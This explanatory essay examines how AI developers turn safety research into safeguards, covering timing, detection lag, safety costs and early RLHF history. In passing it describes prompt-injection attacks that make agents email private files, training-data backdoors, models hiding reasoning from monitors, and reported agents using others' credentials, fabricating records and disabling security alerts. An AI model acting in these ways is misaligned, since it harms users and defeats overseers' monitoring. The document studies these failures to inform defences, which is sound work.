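# When AI developers can turn fast safety research into working safeguards

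## What turning a safety finding into a safeguard involves

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to make that harm less likely. A *finding* is a result of such research, published or internal. A *safeguard* is a measure in use that lowers a risk, such as a training method, a filter, a monitor, a pre-launch test or a limit on who gets access. *Developers*, the companies that train and run the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are mostly responsible for turning findings into safeguards. They don't always manage it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an expert statement, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

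Suppose a university group publishes a paper about a family of models that can browse the web and send email for a user. The group planted instructions in ordinary-looking web pages, and the models followed them and emailed the user's private files to a stranger. Researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. The next version of the family ships in three months. What has to happen for the finding to lead to a safeguard in that version?

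Quite a lot, and three months is already too short for some of it, because of the way developers build these models.

### How developers build a model, and where a safeguard can enter

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes building a model as a series of stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In *pre-training*, they run billions or trillions of these examples through a neural network and adjust its *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge.

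*Post-training* then shapes how the model behaves. It includes further training on selected examples (fine-tuning) and *reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises outputs it doesn't, based on human ratings or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then add software around the model (a chat window, web access, filters), use it inside the company, and release it to customers.

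Internal use needs its own safeguards because a company's staff may give a model far more access than any customer would. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a plan with sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse at scale for external deployment.

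The developer could act on the prompt-injection paper's findings in five places. The times below are rough estimates based on what each change has to modify.

| Entry point | What the developer could do about planted instructions | Soonest the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Remove poisoned pages, or add examples of pages with planted instructions | The next pre-training run |
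| Training method | Generate attacks and reward the model for ignoring them | The next round of post-training, so weeks at best |
| Filter or monitor | Scan each page before the model reads it; ask the user to confirm every email | Days for a change to an existing filter, longer for a new one |
| Launch test | Add the paper's attacks to the tests before release | Days, though a test only informs a decision |
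| Access limit | Switch off email for models that browse, or reserve it for vetted customers | Hours or days |

With three months to go, the developer has very likely finished pre-training the next version, or is close to it. That hardly matters for this paper, but it is decisive for others. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a model misbehave whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger. The natural remedy is cleaner data, which has to wait for a new pre-training run. In November 2026, Anthropic created an opportunity for such changes by postponing pre-training of its next model from that month to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists better pre-training data and better reinforcement learning environments among the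 improvements under way.

A model may not follow a new rule as soon as its developer publishes it. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The new text took effect immediately, but OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect it and that the company was still exploring training methods to get them there, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

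Filters, tests and access limits are separate from the model's weights, so developers can change them quickly. Developers also already have places to add them. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. The one for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on prompt injection, obeying restrictions and deceiving users, so the university group's attacks would add to an existing set of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-sciences model, lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards.

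All of this assumes that the developer keeps the model on its own servers. If it publishes the weights, users can run the model without the filter or the access limit. Only the safeguards added in training remain, and users can remove those too. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo "unlearning", a family of methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model, and that filtering the pre-training data seems to hold up better. Such filtering is the slowest entry point, but it may also be the most durable one for open-weight models.

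### The five steps

Whichever entry point the developer picks, five things have to happen: somebody makes the finding, somebody replicates it on the developer's own model, engineers build the safeguard, somebody with authority decides to ship it, and a team keeps it working.

Findings come from universities, non-profit groups, government institutes and the developers' own researchers, and now partly from AI systems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes "auditor agents", which use a large computing budget to search for misbehaviour by repeatedly altering tasks and environments. They have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a job, and models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* formally includes external research and feedback from academics among the inputs to the company's risk assessments. Dario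 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has based a theory of change partly on safety research spreading between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that safety innovations "once published, could be adopted by other companies", but adoption also depends on the other four steps.

Replication matters because the university group tested the current version of the model, and the next version has different weights and may resist the attack or fail in a worse way. The developer's safety researchers have to run the attack on their own *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model from some point in training. At OpenAI, when an audit exposes a gap in the existing tests, staff validate the result and then build a fixed test from it, which they use to compare models and try out remedies. Outsiders can rarely do this because they lack access to unreleased models. In November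 2026 OpenAI made a partial exception by signing agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they get checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the evaluation, and Apollo is placing a team of six inside the company for four months.

A clean replication can still mislead, because models increasingly recognise tests. In one OpenAI study, models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, adjusting to what they take a test to be about) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better when they notice a test. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production, so such a test is decent evidence about which of two models is safer, though a poor guide to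 how often either will fail.

The people who train the model, serve it and build the product do the engineering. Anthropic drew on these groups when it moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running the finished model) to safety projects. The safeguard they build has to work in production, with the real model, real traffic, limits on delay and cost, and attackers who adapt. A scanner that catches every planted instruction but also blocks a tenth of legitimate web pages would soon be removed. The cost of running a safeguard, or safety tax, also has to be affordable, and it can be large. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

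Engineers can also undermine a good finding by applying it in the wrong place. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a monitor that reads this reasoning can catch some bad behaviour early. But Bengio and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that penalising a model in training whenever the monitor flags its reasoning may teach it to hide that reasoning while still producing the unwanted output.

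Someone then has to approve the safeguard. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. (In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting this framework.) A companion rule in the *Frontier Governance Framework* holds a model back if the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level. In the prompt-injection case, the people who wrote the paper have no role in this process, and the safety researchers who replicated it can only advise. If the fix delays the launch or removes the email feature, approving it is also a business decision.

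Maintaining a safeguard gets the least attention and has no end date. A crowd-sourced study that Bengio and colleagues discuss in their 2025 update collected over 60,000 successful prompt injections, so a filter tuned to one paper's attacks would soon be out of date. Tests also become outdated, since newer models may easily detect that a test environment is artificial when older models did not. The system around the safeguard keeps changing too. At OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled the security alerts. Monitoring and incident-response teams catch such problems, and they need time and authority to do so long after the researchers have moved on to other papers.

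### Measuring the lag

*Implementation lag* is the time from the first public statement of a finding to its first documented adoption, where *adoption* means a developer's documented use of the finding in a model or process it relies on:

lag = date of first documented adoption − date of first public statement

The lag between a safety finding and a safeguard is hard to measure because both dates are hard to establish. Suppose a prompt-injection paper appears on 1 March, the developer has a filter running on 20 March, and the system card mentions the filter on 1 June. If the card gives no start date, the measured lag is three months, although the true lag is nineteen days. If the card never mentions the filter, the lag can't be measured, even though users have been protected since 20 March. Developers have reason to withhold these details, since describing a filter helps people who want to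 get past it.

A developer may also have used the method before anyone published it. If its engineers had the filter running in January and later say so, the lag is negative. If they don't, an observer who sees the paper in March and the system card in June will wrongly credit the paper for a safeguard that was already running.

The average time from finding to safeguard is biased because it leaves out findings that no developer ever adopts, which have no adoption date. It also misleads by pooling changes made at very different points in development. A year may be quick for a change to pre-training data but unacceptably slow for a change to a filter.

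Public records lack detail, and better ones would help. An OECD analysis of 20 organisations, cited by Bengio and colleagues in 2025, found that few disclosed their full methods or checked systematically whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. Embedded assessors could supply some of the missing dates, within limits. Apollo will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI, but OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to attest.

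### "Fast" and "useful"

People who call for faster safety research can mean at least three things. They may want researchers to produce findings quickly, which AI systems that run experiments can help with. They may want developers to ship safeguards soon after a finding, with a short implementation lag. Or they may want safeguards to arrive quickly relative to the growth of capabilities, regardless of how many months that takes.

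The speed of safety research, the speed at which a developer acts on it, and whether the safeguard arrives in time can vary separately. An AI system could write a paper on prompt injection in an afternoon, and the developer could leave it unread for a year. A developer could also take two days to ship a filter based on a ten-year-old idea. A three-month lag would be respectable in most industries, but it is slow if a model that could do ten times the damage with the same flaw is two months away. Speeding up the research alone also doesn't shorten replication, engineering or approval.

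If the speed of safety research is measured relative to the growth of capabilities, it can increase without anybody working faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing that growth "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Anthropic did this on a small scale when it postponed a training run. It gave up at least six weeks, which Amodei called substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American developers.

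Those weeks lengthen the *window*, the time between learning of a risk and the point after which a safeguard comes too late. For the prompt-injection paper, the window may not end on the release date. If attackers haven't picked up the trick, a filter added two weeks after launch may still be in time. If the model already reads web pages inside the company, with access to internal systems, the window may have closed weeks before launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for models with the most dangerous capabilities, those at its "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to deploy them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the first model at that level, based on its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation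 as a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

A finding is *useful* if it leads to a safeguard that lowers a real risk within the window. Adoption alone isn't enough. Developers had adopted defences against prompt injection well before 2026, and the success rate of attacks was falling. Yet for models released up to July 2025, attackers with ten tries still got through about half the time, according to figures that developers reported and Bengio and colleagues reproduced. If the tries were independent (they aren't quite, since attackers learn), such a model would resist about 93 attempts in 100. That would look strong in a launch test with one try per attack, but it is weak protection for a user whose agent reads hundreds of pages a day, some of them hostile.

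A safeguard that misses some attacks can still be worth keeping, because developers stack safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Two filters that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their failures were unrelated. But skilled attackers try to make the failures coincide, and some have built attacks that break each layer in turn.

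## Arguments about when faster research helps

A finding is useful only if the safeguard is running before the window closes. Maintenance comes later, so four of the five steps have to fit into that time:

research time + validation time + engineering time + decision time < window

Validation here covers replicating the finding on the developer's own model and checking that the proposed fix works there.

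In a hypothetical project, research takes six months, validation two, engineering two and the decision one, for a total of eleven. If AI systems make research ten times faster and leave the other stages unchanged, research falls to 0.6 months and the total to 5.6, so the whole process becomes about twice as fast. Even if research took no time, the developer would still need five months. Programmers call this Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a program gains little if most of the running time is elsewhere.

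| Research speed | Total | 4-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11 months | Late by 7 | Late by 5 | In time, 1 to spare |
| Ten times faster | 5.6 months | Late by 1.6 | In time, 0.4 to spare | In time, 6.4 to spare |
| Instant | 5 months | Late by 1 | In time, 1 to spare | In time, 7 to spare |

Faster research alone changes the outcome only for the six-month window. With a four-month window, the developer also has to shorten the other steps. Halving all of them brings the total to 3.1 months with the tenfold research speed-up and 8.5 months without it. With a twelve-month window, even the slow process finishes in time. The extra time gained from faster research still has some value, since nobody knows the length of a real window in advance and a team can use spare months for testing.

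The sum overstates the delay when steps overlap, since engineers can start on a filter while colleagues are still validating it. It also leaves out the time lost when fixes fail, which they often do. Suppose half of all proposed fixes fail validation and send the researchers back to the start. A working fix then takes two attempts on average, and the expected total rises from eleven months to 19. With research ten times faster, it is 8.2 months. But if the faster research is also sloppier, and only one fix in eight passes validation, the expected total is about 24 months, longer than with the slower research, because eight attempts at two months each require 16 months of validation.

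### What sets the window

Different risks have different deadlines, and these aren't necessarily the release date, as the prompt-injection case showed. If a model can break into computer networks, the developer also has to consider when other people will have an equally capable model.

Capability growth shortens all of these windows. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this growth by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months for cyber tasks. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a related measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time in tests by METR.

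At those rates, task length in the example grows about 2.6-fold during an eleven-month process with an eight-month doubling time, and about 2.5-fold during a 5.6-month process with a 4.2-month doubling time. The comparison is rough because the two measures aren't identical, but a developer that had doubled its overall speed would have done little more than keep up.

Release intervals matter for safeguards that have to go into the model's weights, because these wait for the next version. If versions ship every three months, a fix that is ready after 11 months goes out in month 12. A fix that is ready after 5 months goes out in month 6, but so does one that is ready after 5.6 months, so the faster research doesn't bring the release forward. However, finishing in 5.9 months instead of 6.1 moves the fix from the month 9 release to the month 6 release.

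A developer that is six months ahead of its rivals can stop for five and still be in front. Amodei has said that a few months often separate the leading American developers. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research co-wrote, assumes a lead of between one and twelve months. This range is a planning assumption rather than a measurement, and it covers leads from useless to comfortable. Developers may not know how far ahead they are, because rivals keep some of their capabilities private, and a company that underestimates its lead will rush unnecessarily.

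For misuse, the lag of open-weight models may be the most important number. A developer can filter its own model or restrict who gets it. Once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model, anyone can run that one without the safeguards. The interval between the two is the time that defenders have to, say, repair the software that such a model could attack. There are several estimates from 2026:

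- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capabilities, found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general capability index.
- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in an entry of 16 October, put the cyber lag at six to seven months, based on the Chinese model GLM-5.3.

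The true lag could be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train towards, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, an estimate of four months could mean a true lag of nearly eight. But the paper also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because private testers often use outside hosting companies, and faults at those companies can make open models look worse than they are.

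Still, most of these figures are close to half a year. Half a year is the only window in the table where research speed determines the outcome, and the margin was 0.4 months. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI warned that the shrinking lag leaves cyber defenders less time to prepare. A developer can regain some of this time by finding the danger in internal tests before it releases its own model.

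### Late detection

The time available to build a safeguard starts when somebody learns of the risk. Suppose a model gains a dangerous ability in January and the safeguard has to be ready by the following January. Developers have twelve months if they detect the ability immediately, but only six if tests first reveal it in July. The time between a model crossing a danger threshold and an evaluator noticing is called the *detection lag*.

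Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, worked out why some lag is almost unavoidable. They place danger on a single scale. The model's true level is y_t, the threshold is y\*, and r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. Evaluators report the highest level that any test demonstrates, which is a lower bound on the truth. The probability that they notice the crossing is then

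P(detection) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to y_t

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.5 per unit of danger everywhere (another invented number). When the model is one unit past the threshold, an evaluation has a 39% chance of showing that it has crossed. The chance rises to 63% at two units and 86% at four. It is zero at the moment of crossing, because the integral has no width yet, and if nobody has built tests for levels above the threshold, it stays at zero however dangerous the model becomes. They therefore advise dividing the money between tests near the current frontier and much harder ones that nobody needs yet. They attribute long lags to uncertainty about how quickly capabilities will grow and to competition, which can stop developers from building good tests or acting on the results.

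A follow-up simulation in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) examined the effect of limited evaluation budgets. Bova took METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete and projected it from 2025 to 2030 in three-month steps, with that length doubling about every seven months. In the same data, a task that takes a person twice as long typically costs twice as much to run. A thorough evaluation has to include tasks that the model completes 10% to 90% of the time, so its price rises about as fast as the models improve. Bova then cut the budget, assuming that evaluators drop the hardest tasks first, and simulated how often they would notice a model reaching tasks that take a person roughly two weeks.

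The answer depended on the scoring method. One method fits a curve to the model's successes and failures at each task length to find the length at which it succeeds half the time. This worked well even with large budget cuts. The other method, which Bova treats as ordinary practice, adds up success rates weighted by difficulty, and it worked only with close to a full budget. Without the hard tasks, even a very capable model can't score high enough to reach the threshold, so detection came late or, in a growing share of runs, not at all before 2030.

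This is stronger evidence for better scoring than for how many months of lag to expect. The simulated models succeed and fail according to the same kind of curve that the better method fits, an advantage the method may not have with real models. The cost figures exclude staff time. Bova calculates the median lag only from runs in which detection eventually happened, which excludes the worst failures, just as an average implementation lag excludes findings that nobody adopts. The seven-month doubling time is also out of date, and faster growth raises the price of a full evaluation sooner.

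Detection can also come early. Developers making a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) often assume that evaluators will see weaker precursors before a dangerous ability arrives. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that whether this assumption holds depends on how well anyone can measure and predict capabilities. Where it holds, three months of warning would extend the four-month window to seven months, leaving enough time for the 5.6-month process that was otherwise too slow.

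### The safety tax and who will pay it

A developer may have a safeguard ready in time but not use it because it costs too much. It may also be able to gain more time to prepare safeguards by slowing AI development, but decline because of the cost.

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the safety tax as the ratio of safety work to capabilities work that a technology needs, with both counted in dollars or researcher-months. At a 10% tax, a developer spends ten cents on safety for every dollar on capabilities. The ratio covers both research and the running cost of safeguards, and it changes as the technology becomes more powerful. Some problems have a lasting solution that is cheap to apply, such as fire-resistant materials in buildings. Others need continual spending, such as computer security, where each advance opens new routes for attackers. Most problems are a mixture of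 the two, though prompt injection has so far looked a lot like computer security.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to start low, peak while much of the research is still to be done, and then settle at some long-run level. Whether people manage to pay probably depends most on how high the peak is, then on how suddenly it comes, how long it lasts, and lastly the long-run level. A tax that never rose above 0.1% would be fairly easy to pay, while a tax of a thousand times capability spending would need, in his words, "some very serious coordination". He guesses that for AI the peak comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

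Faster research can lower that peak by reducing the cost of the research. It doesn't reduce the cost of running the safeguard, such as Constantin's figure of about 20% extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring, unless researchers work on that specifically. Spending more also can't remove some delays. Cotton-Barratt notes that some safety work may be impossible to start until models reach a certain capability, and that some things take time to think through. If two of the six research months in the example are spent waiting for such a model, a tenfold speed-up of the remaining four gives a total of 7.4 months instead of 5.6, and the safeguard misses the six-month window.

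Competition makes it harder for companies to pay for safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, by quevivasbien, Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, presents an economic model in which each competitor splits its spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which improves its position against rivals. Bova and colleagues surveyed models of this type and found that, under a wide range of assumptions, the companies in them compete by sacrificing safety. These models show that a company can sincerely want a safeguard and still not buy it, though they can't show how much safety real companies sacrifice.

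In Plans A to D, Greenblatt proposes what to do at different levels of willingness, from a great deal (Plan A) to almost none (Plan D).

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a scenario called Plan A, which needs governments to act. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it as a call to slow everything down. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, adds that the deal would prohibit rapid jumps in capability from automated AI research. It would also require developers to publish what they do in their frontier training data centres, including their alignment techniques. With ten extra years, most of the windows discussed here would be long enough for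 research at ordinary speed. Publication would also help adoption, since a developer could copy a rival's safeguard instead of reinventing it.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi describes the loudest objection to Plan A as the claim that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so nobody should make large sacrifices to delay it. Someone who expects to have that much time should also care less about speeding up safety research on superintelligence, but no less about speeding up research on flaws in products that people use today.

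Plan B involves less agreement between countries but still a good deal of government backing, and its options include sabotaging rival projects. Under Plan C, a responsible company is in the lead and mostly on its own. Its leaders will accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, though they lean towards carrying on. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* recommends using most of the company's lead for a pause, and pausing late, once its AI systems can do the safety research themselves, because each month of pause then produces more research than it would have earlier.

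That argument holds as long as research is the slow step. But the roadmap also predicts that still more capable systems would bring limited gains, because people would have to hold them back until they understood the work well enough to validate it. If the same few hundred people have to check the results, a month of pause with AI researchers a hundred times faster than people may not achieve much more than a month with researchers ten times faster. The roadmap openly accepts that pausing late also raises the risk that the company loses control of its AI before the pause. It describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C.

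Under Plan D, the company trains ever more capable systems and its safety team can't stop it. Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* had described a very similar situation in January 2025. In it, ten employees are seriously worried about AI systems acting against their developer's wishes, while the rest of the company claims to care about the problem but does little about it. The ten are free to try things, but they have little influence, and they keep their jobs mainly because tolerating them is easier than firing them. Shlegeris assumes they get about 3% of the company's computing power. Colleagues will remove any safeguard that uses many resources or makes anyone else's job harder.

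In the timing formula, decision time is close to zero for a safeguard that stays within the team, but may be infinite for one that changes how other people work. So Shlegeris favours methods that are complicated only for the team that runs them, and asks outsiders to do research that the ten can import and use on a small budget.

Commenters thought this was too hopeful. One, drawing on experience at Google, argued that there are "approximately zero useful things" that leave everyone's workflow alone, since even getting information in a large company means bothering somebody. He later made one exception for after-the-fact monitoring of the company's internal use of its models, which would disturb people only a little. Commenters also disagreed about the 3% figure. Ten people among a thousand researchers are 1% of the staff, but another commenter, who had argued for the higher figure before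 Shlegeris used it, thought the ten could get more than their share by choosing projects the company would find reasonable anyway. The first commenter answered that a team whose work the company values less would get under 1%, perhaps 0.3%, though he thought useful work was still possible with that much.

Nobody in that exchange had measurements, but the disagreement matters especially for automated research, because AI systems that run experiments need computing power. A company that gives its safety team 0.3% of its computing power limits how much those systems can speed up the team's work, however fast they are in principle. A company unwilling to spend much on safety therefore slows the research as well as the adoption of safeguards.

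### Is adoption the bottleneck?

One view is that safety findings are plentiful but too few developers use them. In support of this, the Singapore Consensus states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Shlegeris's scenario also supports this view, since the ten people in it could substantially reduce the risk with cheap, simple methods. A commenter on his post argued that techniques count only if companies deploy them in time.

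If the remedy is already known, the research time in the formula is zero. The example then takes five months, and making research ten times faster saves no time. The developer would do better to hire engineers and persuade whoever approves the launch.

The best reply is that past incidents are a biased sample. They come from existing models and are mostly kinds of failure that researchers had seen before. For systems more capable than the people who supervise them, there may be no remedy to adopt. The roadmap for Plan C assumes a developer that wants to do the right thing and has months to do it, and still predicts failure more often than not. The roadmap attributes this to limited resources, so more time would help. Greater readiness to adopt remedies would not be enough by itself, because much of the plan is research that nobody has done.

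If a remedy instead needs five years of research and the other steps take as long as before, the total is 65 months. Tenfold faster research cuts this to 11 months, making the process nearly six times as fast, whereas the same speed-up only doubled the pace of the original process. Research speed therefore matters most for the problems furthest from a solution, but only if that kind of research can be sped up. If the five years consist mainly of hard thinking about what "aligned" should mean for such a system, AI systems may be worse at it than at running experiments.

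People who stress adoption can reasonably reply here too that even if eleven months of brilliant research produces a remedy, somebody still has to deploy it. A company that won't install a monitor that adds little burden today is unlikely to accept a more burdensome solution tomorrow. The roadmap similarly argues that rivals will use a solution to alignment if it adds little burden, but that those racing hard won't if it remains burdensome. A leader that takes on too much of that burden could itself fall behind.

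Both sides seem right about different risks. For failures like those of 2025 and 2026, it is better to focus first on adoption. For systems that people can't reliably check, it is better to focus first on research, and researchers should make low running costs one of their goals, because developers won't adopt a method they can't afford to run, however much time they have.

### Waiting for mature research, or starting early

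Some safeguards are ready in rough form years before anyone understands them well. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that developers should start using rough versions early and improve them, rather than wait for better evidence.

Karnofsky's argument starts from the difficulty of the research. Regulators of nuclear plants study a specific, limited set of accidents that damage the reactor core. AI could contribute to a much longer and vaguer list of harms, and the systems that would cause the worst of them don't exist yet. To assess whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon, a developer would have to know which steps the AI could help with, for which weapons and which kinds of people, how to recognise a model that can do this, and how to prevent theft of its weights. Mature answers could easily take decades. Karnofsky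 proposes that developers treat risk management the way they treat products, by releasing an early version, seeing what goes wrong, and revising it.

Karnofsky's main examples are if-then commitments, in which a company promises certain protections if its models show certain abilities. OpenAI labelled its first set of commitments "Beta", Google DeepMind called its own exploratory, and Anthropic said it expected rapid changes. Critics complained that these documents were vague. Karnofsky thinks the critics should instead ask how often a company revises its commitments and whether it resolves the questions it listed as open. He wasn't satisfied by that standard either, because at the end of 2024 he found few public revisions, and many companies had published no commitments.

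An early version of a safeguard can help meet the timing condition because it accepts a smaller benefit in return for much shorter research and validation. For example, a crude filter might take three months from start to finish and stop 60% of attacks. The developer in the earlier example, who had a four-month window, would have been too late even with instant research, but could deploy this filter in time. Users would then have some protection while researchers worked on a better one. The developer would also learn how real attackers respond to the filter, which laboratory work couldn't reveal.

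Karnofsky has two groups of opponents. One wants to delay AI development until risk management can give high assurance. The other wants to delay regulation until the science is settled and let development continue. He replies to both that the wait would be very long.

Supporters of delaying development can argue from a point he concedes, that solid evidence may be impossible to get until systems that clearly pose the risk exist, by which time the danger may be significant. Developers can learn from mistakes if they can detect and survive them. When a filter lets through some prompt injections, for example, developers can study those failures and improve the filter. But a safeguard against an AI system that hides its intentions might seem to work perfectly until its first failure, which could be too severe to recover from. Supporters of delay conclude that it is more sensible to avoid building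 a system that poses such a risk.

The best defence of Karnofsky's position is that developers would need to start early even if there were a delay. Even AI 2040 proposes a delay of only ten years, and Karnofsky thinks safety methods could take decades to mature. If so, developers would still have to use unfinished methods after ten years, and it would help if they had practised with earlier versions. The delay would also give them more time between revisions. Slowing down and starting early are quite compatible, although their supporters tend to argue as if one had to choose.

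The case for delaying regulation is stronger for rules than for safeguards. A company can revise its own policy whenever it likes, while a legislature that wants to correct a bad law has to fight another political battle, perhaps without the majority that passed it. Karnofsky accepts this and suggests laws that leave the details open, such as one requiring outside audits or one creating a public institute that can publish advice but not enforce it. But such laws depend on companies to fill in the details in good faith, and a company that can revise its policy freely can also weaken it.

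Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. His argument is convenient for developers because it lets them keep building and write the first draft of their own rules. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason for someone outside the company to check whether the revisions happen.

How early to start also depends on how easily a developer can undo the choice. If a prompt filter turns out to block legitimate pages, engineers can switch it off the same afternoon, so a few days of validation may be enough. A mistake in the pre-training data stays in the model until the next pre-training run, and a company can't recall a model's weights once it has published them. For decisions like these, two months of validation is worthwhile, even if it means missing a release.

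## Case histories of techniques from first paper to product

OpenAI took more than four years to bring one safety technique from its first paper to paying customers, and about three months to bring another. The histories of six techniques help explain the difference. Developers adopted four of them: learning from human preferences, the instruction hierarchy, inoculation prompting, and a rule against penalising a model's written reasoning. Text watermarking and CaMeL, a strict defence against prompt injection, have had much less success.

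### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got around this by training a second neural network to predict what people would prefer, and using its predictions as the reward. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind. Their contractors watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better clip in each pair. The second network, now usually called a reward model, gave each clip a score, and the team adjusted it until the scores fitted the choices under this assumption:

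P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. If they are equal, the person is equally likely to pick either clip. If R₁ is one point higher, the chance of picking clip 1 is 73%, and if it is three points higher, the chance is 95%. The team also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, since they sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

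The method needed little human work. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and each task required between half an hour and five hours of their time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although a reward for backflips is hard to write by hand.

Christiano and colleagues presented the method partly as a response to worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from ours. In 2017 OpenAI had no product that could use it. The company began selling access to a language model in June 2020, when it opened its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. By then researchers had moved the method from games to language, training models to write in a given style and to summarise text.

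On 27 January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that the InstructGPT models had become the default on the company's API. OpenAI called this the first time its alignment research had reached its product. The announcement came four years and seven months after the 2017 paper, but only about 19 months after the API opened.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the method. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, on these, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts to train the language model to give answers that the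 reward model scored highly. Training the largest model this way took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training.

Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's (21% versus 41%).

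At first, InstructGPT's training made it worse than GPT-3 at some standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues called such losses an alignment tax and warned, "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." They removed most of the losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into the reinforcement learning. Because the researchers had reduced the losses themselves, the decision to ship the model was much easier.

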